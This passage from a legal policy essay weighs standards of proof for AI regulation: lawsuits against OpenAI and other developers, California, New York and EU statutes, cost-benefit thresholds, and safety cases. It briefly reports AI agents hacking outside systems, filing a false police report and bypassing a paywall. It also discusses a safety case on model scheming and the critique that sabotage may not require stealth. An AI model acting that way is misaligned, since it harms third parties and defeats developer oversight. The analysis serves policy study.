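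Florida also argues that OpenAI has already endorsed what the state is asking for. It says the company's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses asked his sailors to do so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that any outside limit would be ruinous. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that policy should cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company can consistently support a limit on everyone and oppose one that applies only to itself. If only OpenAI stops, its rivals continue, so the order averts less harm and hurts OpenAI more than an industry-wide limit would.

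Shortly before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. During the pause, an injunction would neither burden the company much nor prevent much. It would matter if OpenAI wanted to resume training before an outside reviewer was satisfied.

In federal court, Florida would probably find it hardest to show that irreparable harm is likely, as *Winter* requires. A state judge may require less, because Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to protect public health or safety. That presumption is reasonable when a factory exceeds a pollution limit, since lawmakers have already decided that exceeding it is dangerous, but it is less reasonable here because Florida's deceptive practices law sets no limit on training AI models.

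The hardest part of Florida's case in state court is therefore probably the legal claim. Florida has some evidence that OpenAI misled customers. Its complaint contrasts advertisements that present ChatGPT as reliable with a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. But misleading advertisements justify only an order about advertising. To stop development, Florida has to show that building the models is a public nuisance, and courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of opioids.

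Even if Florida wins, the judge will have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail. An order that required only a third party's approval would put the burden of proof on OpenAI without setting a risk threshold. One reviewer might approve a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and another might reject it.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over chats that allegedly coached users to harm themselves or others. They want an even stricter condition, which would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Nobody can guarantee that with current methods, so the condition would in practice ban OpenAI from developing such models.

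### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. They want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

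The suit rests on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that hack other people's computers
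- releasing models that their developers could lose control of

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response.

Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) adds several incidents to Florida's list. It says AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These are real intrusions into other people's affairs, but they are far less serious than the deaths of "literally every human being on the planet," which the nonprofits also mention.

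They try to close that gap by quoting the executives. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly". These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are much weaker as estimates of it. Altman spoke years before ChatGPT existed, and Amodei's figure leaves open what would go wrong, when, and how much Anthropic's own models would contribute.

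The nonprofits also quote a document that Anthropic filed in November before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company can be liable to investors for false statements in such a filing, so it has reason to be careful. But it can also be liable for leaving out a risk, which encourages it to list every serious danger it can think of. The warning supports the claim that the harm could be enormous, but it is little evidence of how likely that harm is.

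Before a judge considers any of this, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations. It held that an organisation can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. Federal judges are more suspicious of such spending, as *Clapper* showed.

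The hardest element for the nonprofits to prove is probably that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. A business practice is unlawful under the statute if it violates another law. Hacking does, but computer-crime laws usually require a person to have acted knowingly, and the companies will say they never told their agents to break in. It is harder to find a law against building a more capable model. The nonprofits could call the practice unfair instead, but California judges may decline to use the unfair competition law to settle complex economic policy, such as whether to freeze an industry.

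The companies may also argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier AI. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges cannot call a practice unfair if the legislature has clearly permitted it. The state's main law on frontier models requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but requiring them to disclose a practice does not clearly permit it.

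### A case with a known victim

A San Francisco judge had acted within days in a much narrower case. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend, who had also threatened her, had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. Police had arrested him in January on four felony charges, and a court had found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. But he was about to go free because the state had taken too long to transfer him there.

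On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also ordered the company to give the woman's lawyers copies of the chats.

The feared harm had a known victim, a known source and a recent history, so the judge did not need to forecast what AI might do in general. The order also did OpenAI almost no harm, because the company had already suspended the account on 8 April. Under Posner's formula for injunctions, when the harm to the defendant is that small, even a modest chance that the woman would win could justify the order.

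She still had reason to want a court order because, according to her lawsuit, OpenAI's automated system had suspended the account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and an employee restored it the next day. If that is true, the company missed a real danger after its own software had flagged it. Such a mistake is easy to understand when real threats are rare. If 98% of flagged accounts belonged to harmless people, a reviewer who restored all of them would be right 98% of the time but miss every dangerous user.

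Causation is the hardest element to prove here. The woman has to show that OpenAI's carelessness contributed to the stalking, and that blocking one account makes her safer even though the man could use another chatbot. The second requirement mattered less in April because blocking the account put so little burden on OpenAI.

The user had the most to lose from a mistaken order, but he did not take part in the hearing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* objects that a court may violate his freedom of speech if it takes away a tool for writing without hearing him. The article also questions one of the most alarming pieces of evidence, a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" that the woman's lawyers had cited as an example of violent planning. After reading the exhibits, the law professor Eugene Volokh thought it probably referred to the man's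 theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women harms the fetus. Emergency hearings leave little time to catch such errors, which is a good reason for orders like Kahn's to expire quickly.

### What American AI laws count as catastrophic

Legislatures can settle questions in advance that judges would otherwise have to decide case by case. California, New York and the European Union have each written a risk threshold for frontier AI into law, and California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that contained one.

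| Law | Risk it covers | What it triggers | Who judges the risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Disclosure and incident reports | The developer |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | An "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or similar harm | A ban on release, plus safety plans and audits | The developer, with yearly outside audits |
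| New York's RAISE Act as amended, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Disclosure and faster incident reports | The developer |
| The EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports; possible withdrawal | The developer, then the European Commission |

SB 53 gives precise figures for the size of a catastrophe but none for its probability. "Foreseeable" excludes a complete surprise and "material" excludes a trivial risk, but one developer might consider a 1-in-10,000 chance material and another might not. The two measures of harm are similar in size, since regulators value each death at about $13 million, which makes 50 deaths equal to about $650 million.

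Under the law, the harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that people could easily get elsewhere, which is close to the concept of marginal risk that Bommasani and his co-authors proposed. Because the casualties must come from a single incident, the law would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides. Most of the harms in Florida's original complaint therefore fall outside the law.

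SB 53 applies most strictly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from any models they use only internally.

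Each developer decides which test results count as dangerous and what it will do about them. If it breaks its own plan, the attorney general can sue without proving that anyone was in danger. This makes the law much easier to enforce than nuisance law, but it gives developers a reason to promise little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company like OpenAI, which the Florida Attorney General's Office valued at over $850 billion.

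SB 53 requires surprisingly strong evidence before a developer has to report an incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was physically hurt, would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Incidents that hurt nobody are the easiest source of evidence about rare disasters, and requiring reports of more of them would add little burden. But tens of thousands of trivial reports could make the serious ones hard to find, so a wider rule would need a way to sort them.

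The law requires less proof from employees who raise concerns. It protects staff who work on serious safety incidents from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if they turn out to be wrong. This is sensible because a mistaken internal warning usually leads only to an investigation, and many people could die if a warning is missed.

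SB 1047 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. In negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what it would cost to avoid. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of an attack causing $10 billion in harm by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would avert an expected $10 million of harm, so releasing the model without it would probably be unreasonable. This is the logic of the action threshold, and it can justify precautions against an improbable disaster. But the developer would have had to estimate the probabilities with no track record, knowing that a court might later disagree.

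Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size instead of by how people would use them. He warned that this might give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models that could be just as dangerous. His criticism of the bill's scope was fair, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. The bigger difference is that SB 53, unlike the vetoed bill, does not ban the release of any model.

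In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Legislators in both states thus voted to restrict releases based on predicted harm, but both governors would accept only duties to disclose.

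### Europe's presumption of risk

The EU AI Act deals with missing evidence by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. If a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this with well-supported arguments. If it offers none, stricter duties apply even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

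The amount of computing is a crude measure of risk, because a small, efficient model can be more dangerous than a large, inefficient one. But a developer can calculate it before any harm occurs, and experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree on it. It works well enough for deciding whom to inspect, because inspecting the developer of a harmless model does limited damage.

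Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. It focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model stays within those limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

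As with a new drug, the company has to justify the release beforehand. But a drug company has to convince the FDA, whereas an AI developer applies limits it has set itself. The developer must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it, but the model can go on sale without the office's approval.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and the Act demands more evidence as its measures become more intrusive. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model and ask the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", though the Act sets no separate standard of evidence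 for this step, the most drastic one. EU judges would probably supply a standard, since *Pfizer* already requires scientific support and a proportionate response.

The Act's largest gap is that it exempts research, testing and development before release. According to a Euronews report summarised by Bot Mutiny, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 about agents that had hacked outside organisations, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied. An agent can attack a real company during a test, so a law that applies only after release can fail to cover that danger. SB 53 does better here because it also covers internal use, but it requires only disclosure.

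### Access and withdrawal by executive action

The US government imposed the fastest restriction of 2026 without a new statute or a court order. In June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that developers now need a licence in practice.

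Early access lets the government gather evidence with fairly little burden on developers. A 30-day review lets government experts test a model before criminals can use it, and if they find nothing, the developer loses at most a month. The order's disclaimer does not cover what happens if they do find something, which is when a risk threshold would be most useful. A developer that expects the government to block a release may delay it or weaken the model even without an official decision.

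Export controls give the government unusual freedom to act on a prediction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote mainly to keep American technology from strengthening other countries' armed forces, sets no minimum probability of harm. It also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which judges usually check whether an agency had evidence and gave sensible reasons. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a court is much less likely to examine whether the danger was real.

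Anthropic had more protection when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk than it would have had against an export control. Judges could read the four-page memo behind the designation, and Judge Lin found that the predicted sabotage did not fit what Anthropic could do. If the memo had concerned an export control, she might never have considered Anthropic's capabilities.

Publishing some of the evidence could be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon could help others do the same. But an agency must still consider an issue properly when secrecy limits what it can publish, as the Ninth Circuit held about attacks on nuclear plants. The government could publish the type of danger, the kind of test that revealed it and what the developer had to change, and show the details to a judge in private.

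The administration has been reluctant to go even that far. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The dates of the June withdrawal don't show whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw in those 19 days or the department decided that there had been no danger. If Anthropic fixed a flaw, the government prevented possible harm with modest disruption, but if there was no danger, Anthropic's customers lost two useful models because of a false alarm. Unless officials disclose what happened, nobody outside the government can check how accurate their forecasts are before the next withdrawal.

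## Which standard of proof suits which AI policy decision?

A government can accept more mistakes when it makes AI developers report incidents than when it makes them stop training models. A needless report wastes a few hours of staff time, while a needless halt could delay useful research for years. A single standard of proof for every AI measure would therefore be too strict for reporting rules or too lax for bans.

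Regulators should weigh how easily a mistake can be undone as well as how much harm it does. A developer can release a delayed model later, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. A regulator can therefore justify delaying such a release on weaker evidence than it would need to delay a model that runs only on the company's own servers, where the company can switch it off.

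Who holds the information also matters. Developers know how their models perform in internal tests, so it makes sense for them to bear the burden of proof on that question. They know much less than a government about which terrorist groups want biological weapons, and requiring developers to prove that no such group exists would amount to a ban.

The table suggests what a law could require an agency or court to find before it imposes each measure.

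| Measure | What the law could require | Legal model | Danger of acting too easily | Danger of acting too rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Credible evidence that this type of incident can lead to serious harm, with no finding about a particular model | Environmental disclosure | Trivial reports hide the serious ones | Nobody learns from near misses |
| Compelled testing | Reason to suspect a dangerous ability, or a simple trigger such as computing power | The EU AI Act | Testing costs money and may expose secrets | Dangerous abilities stay hidden |
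| Delayed release for a fixed period | Substantial evidence of a realistic route to catastrophe, which the developer may then rebut | Emergency restraining orders | Users wait for a safe and useful model | Criminals get the model before anyone finds the flaw |
| Halt to training | Proof that the risk more likely than not exceeds a stated figure | The Benzene case | Research stops, or moves to less careful developers | Developers lose control of a model before the regulator acts |
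| Permanent ban | Clear and convincing evidence that the risk exceeds a stated figure and that no milder measure would be enough | Psychiatric commitment and the 1991 asbestos ruling | Society loses the benefits for decades | A disaster that nobody can reverse |

A legislature can also impose a ban without proving anything to a court. The American think tank AEI points out that the EU AI Act prohibits some uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, whatever an assessment of the trade-offs would find. That approach suits a narrow use that many people consider wrong in itself, but it is a poor model for banning frontier AI, which has thousands of uses, some of them medical.

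### A disaster that costs $1,000 billion

Suppose frontier AI might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A measure's action threshold is the probability of disaster above which the measure is worthwhile, and it equals the measure's cost divided by the harm it would avert. Incident reporting that costs $10 million and would avert 1% of the harm, or $10 billion, has a threshold of 0.1%. A halt to training that costs $50 billion and would avert 20% of the harm, or $200 billion, has a threshold of 25%.

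| Measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Compelled testing | $200 million | 4% | 0.5% |
| Delayed release | $2 billion | 5% | 4% |
| Halt to training | $50 billion | 20% | 25% |

These costs and effects are invented, but published estimates of the risk show which choices depend on the probability. The typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction at 0.38%, and the typical AI specialist put it at 3%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The survey by Saeri and colleagues gave 21.5%, but it asked about catastrophes and not only extinction, so the figures serve here only as a range.

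At a probability of 0.38%, only incident reporting is worthwhile. Compelled testing becomes worthwhile at 3% and delayed release at 12%, while the halt isn't worthwhile even at 21.5%. The disagreement over probability therefore matters most for testing and delay. Some forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 are as low as 0.01%. At that probability, even reporting wouldn't be worthwhile, but the expected loss would be only $9 million.

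Whether a halt is worthwhile depends just as much on the size of the disaster. If the disaster killed a million people, a loss that American regulators would value at about $13 trillion, the same halt would be worthwhile at any risk above 1.9%. Two people who both put the risk at 3% could therefore disagree about a halt because they imagine disasters of different sizes.

When estimates are this far apart, a law that lets an agency act only if the risk more likely than not exceeds a threshold can fail, as it did with the two engineers who disagreed about an explosion. If an agency gives 60% weight to the 0.38% estimate and 40% to the 12% estimate, its weighted average is about 5%. That is high enough to justify delaying a release, but under such a law the agency would have to allow it, because the lower estimate has more weight. AI laws should therefore require agencies to use the weighted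 average.

Checking the experts' track records would not settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the other to have a 95% chance of scoring better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities still let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such tracking is useful for forecasting what models will be able to do next year, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a disaster has a 1% or a 0.1% chance.

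A measure that moves development elsewhere has a higher action threshold. If half of the halt's benefit disappears because other companies or countries continue the work, it averts 10% of the harm instead of 20%, and the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. If more than three quarters of the benefit disappears, the losses from the halt exceed any harm it could avert, so no probability would justify it. The public would lose somewhat less, because people could use the rivals' models, but a halt that covers one company is still much harder to justify than one that covers the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The arithmetic supports this view, though the executive also had a commercial reason to hold it.

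### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some scholars would avoid probabilities by using *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein's 2024 article *‘We simply do not know’* quotes an example from Gardiner. Option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B.

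Tokson (2024) applies this reasoning to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare. He argues that regulating now is better than waiting for exact figures, because nobody can calculate the risk precisely and most AI experts consider it substantial. He cites a survey in which a majority of experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2022 tournament, however, at least half of the AI specialists gave 3% or less, so the claim about most experts depends on which group one asks and how.

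Phillips-Robins (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that maximin, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcomes, often cannot choose between real policies because they all share the same worst outcome. A regulated AI industry might still cause human extinction, and so might a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have helped to stop.

Tokson's wording partly avoids this problem, because he would regulate if doing so "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". But judging whether a risk is meaningful, and how far a rule reduces it, requires estimating probabilities. His argument therefore supports acting on rough estimates, which is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

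Sunstein, like Gardiner, would use maximin mainly when following it sacrifices little and avoids a much worse outcome. Incident reporting easily meets these conditions, but a long halt probably doesn't, since Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also lose "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. Earlier writers offered genetically modified crops and nuclear power as good cases for maximin, but Sunstein says these examples now look badly out of date.

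He also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms that are up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the other harms, even the most likely ones.

If regulators know at least the range of possible outcomes, Sunstein recommends *breakeven analysis*, in which they check whether a measure would be worthwhile even at the unfavourable end. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth adopting, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall.

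### When the stakes have no limit

At Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, the $50 billion halt is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 0.04%. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger, the threshold drops to about 1 in 2.4 million. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, so a person can justify any restriction by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*.

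Opponents of the restriction can use the same method by arguing that the halted model might have prevented a plague that kills everyone, which is also an infinite loss. The formula then compares one infinity with another and gives no answer.

One response is a credibility filter like the one in the 1986 environmental rule, which excludes disasters that rest on conjecture. An AI regulator could require a description of how the disaster would happen, with some evidence for each step. This would exclude the fear that a chatbot will discover new physics and destroy the planet, but not the fear that AI agents will break into other companies' systems, which agents have done.

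Phillips-Robins objects that a plausibility test needs numbers, since a 0.01% chance of a reactor accident may be acceptable when a 0.001% chance of a novel pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He is right that the test cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. It can still remove unsupported claims before anyone calculates the risks, much as judges exclude unreliable expert testimony before a jury weighs the rest. But it also excludes some real dangers that nobody has evidence for yet. If regulators had applied such a test in 2020, it might have excluded the risk of AI agents attacking outside companies.

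Another response is to set a probability floor, like the minimum Masur defends in security cases, but a floor can rule out cheap and sensible measures. With a floor of 1%, a regulator who put the risk at 0.38% would have to reject the $10 million reporting rule, even though the rule would avert an expected $38 million of harm. A developer could also divide a 2% risk into four risks of 0.5% and argue that each falls below the floor.

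Phillips-Robins would treat estimates with more suspicion as the claimed benefits grow, rather than use a floor or rely on the numbers alone. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain an error than a claim that it will save ten. If the case for a measure relied on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to explain in words why the danger is plausible. This approach would leave officials a lot of discretion, but a court or legislature could at least read the explanation and challenge it.

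### Making the developer argue that a model is safe

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A legal duty to produce a safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer, as approval rules for new drugs do.

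Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that, according to tests, Gemini lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praised it as unusually explicit but found serious gaps. They challenged the claim that severe harm would require exceptional stealth, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. If an honest mistake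 can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, sabotage might too. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, was weaker because the loss fell below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini was not highly stealthy on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would not be highly stealthy in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Judging whether a safety case has succeeded requires a risk threshold.

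A safety case can fail badly when nobody challenges it. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The military had paid the manufacturers to write the aircraft's safety case, which left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the crash, says that such documents had created a culture of "paper safety" (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The safety engineer Nancy Leveson blames confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

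AI could make this worse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), also by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, warns that developers in a hurry may use AI to write safety cases that look coherent but that nobody at the company understands. The paper proposes testing whether the executive who approves a model can explain the safety argument, predict how the model would behave in new circumstances, and list what he or she doesn't understand. The researchers have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

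Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Outside reviewers can then try to prove the argument wrong, as DeepMind's did, and four person-months of their time costs very little compared with training a frontier model. But *Safety Cases* points out that very little research has tested whether safety cases make anything safer, so a regulator should treat one as one side's argument, not as proof.

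The timing of a safety case also matters. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers write their safety cases around tests of a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, as well as because the engines passed their final tests. If the law required a first version of the safety case before training, the developer could still change the design cheaply.

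### Commitments that depend on test results

A developer can promise in advance what it will do if a model passes a certain test, rather than argue about the evidence when a danger appears. Anthropic made such promises in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies later adopted similar policies. For example, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

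The policy led Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025, but the company dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

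The commitment also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had reached the next threshold, because that finding could force it to pause while its rivals continued. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave this as a reason for the change. They were critical of the change at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would probably not keep. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The older policy made an exception for cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards, but many people had understood the promise as binding.

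These are mainly weaknesses of voluntary promises that a company enforces against itself. A law could apply the same triggers to every developer, have an outside body interpret the results, and specify who loses when a test is ambiguous. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity against itself when it added safeguards, but their cost was reasonable, and a pause would cost far more. The law could also make the consequences more gradual, with a worrying result leading first to outside testing and then to a short delay, so that a developer would lose less by reporting it honestly. No national law would bind foreign rivals, though, so a trigger for a long halt would still need agreement between countries.

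### Presuming the worst when a developer withholds evidence

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes legal presumptions against developers who do not test their models or do not share the results. Courts would presume that AI behaves unpredictably and that nobody should use it where it could seriously hurt people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a detailed analysis of the model's behaviour, having independent experts test it in realistic conditions, and letting outsiders check the data.

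Rane compares this with *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The court let him win without showing who had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall from warehouses unless someone has been. The comparison is imperfect because in most American states the doctrine only allows a jury to infer carelessness and leaves the burden of proof with the plaintiff. The inference also depends on a known kind of accident, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

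The rule on destroyed evidence is a closer model. If a party to a federal lawsuit deletes emails or other electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to that party. That rule requires an intent to hide evidence, whereas Rane's presumption would also apply to a developer that never ran the test.

Withholding evidence is often a weak sign of danger, because developers also keep secrets from competitors and hackers. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that developers withhold test results for 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. If a developer withholds its results, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 6%. That might justify a delay, but the model is still about 94% likely to be safe.

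The better argument for the presumption is that developers will usually show a regulator their results in private if doing so can end a delay. This argument doesn't support a ban or a large award of damages, because a mistake there does much more harm and the developer may have had no reliable test to run. Rane's presumption against using AI wherever it could do serious harm is also too broad. It would discourage a hospital from using a system that diagnoses patients better than its doctors until the developer had met every condition.

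DeepMind has published a safety case and Anthropic has published reports on its own incidents, so Rane's claim that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no analyses of how their models could go wrong is incorrect. The narrower complaint that the companies choose what to publish is fair.

### How the rules change behaviour

If a regulator can act only on strong evidence, a developer can protect itself by not collecting any. A company that never tests whether its model can help make a weapon has no test result for the regulator to use. A strict standard of proof for halts and bans therefore works much better if the law also requires developers to test their models, and penalizes them for failing to test but not for reporting an unwelcome result.

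Weak requirements instead tempt officials to overreact to slight evidence or misuse it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was even a 1% chance that terrorists were acquiring a weapon of mass destruction, the United States should treat it as a certainty (Designing Decisions' *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*). Acting on a 1% chance can be sensible, but treating it as a certainty exaggerates the expected harm a hundredfold. Officials who may act on slight evidence can also use it against a company they dislike, as Judge Lin found the government had done to Anthropic.

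Low thresholds can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on testing, the cost would be 2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and twice the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. California's SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its strictest duties only to developers above a revenue threshold.

Vague requirements give power to whoever interprets them. When a law prohibits "unreasonable" risk, the developer interprets the word first, then perhaps an agency, and years later a judge. DeepMind has said that society should decide which harms count as severe, but until a legislature does, the company's staff have to decide.

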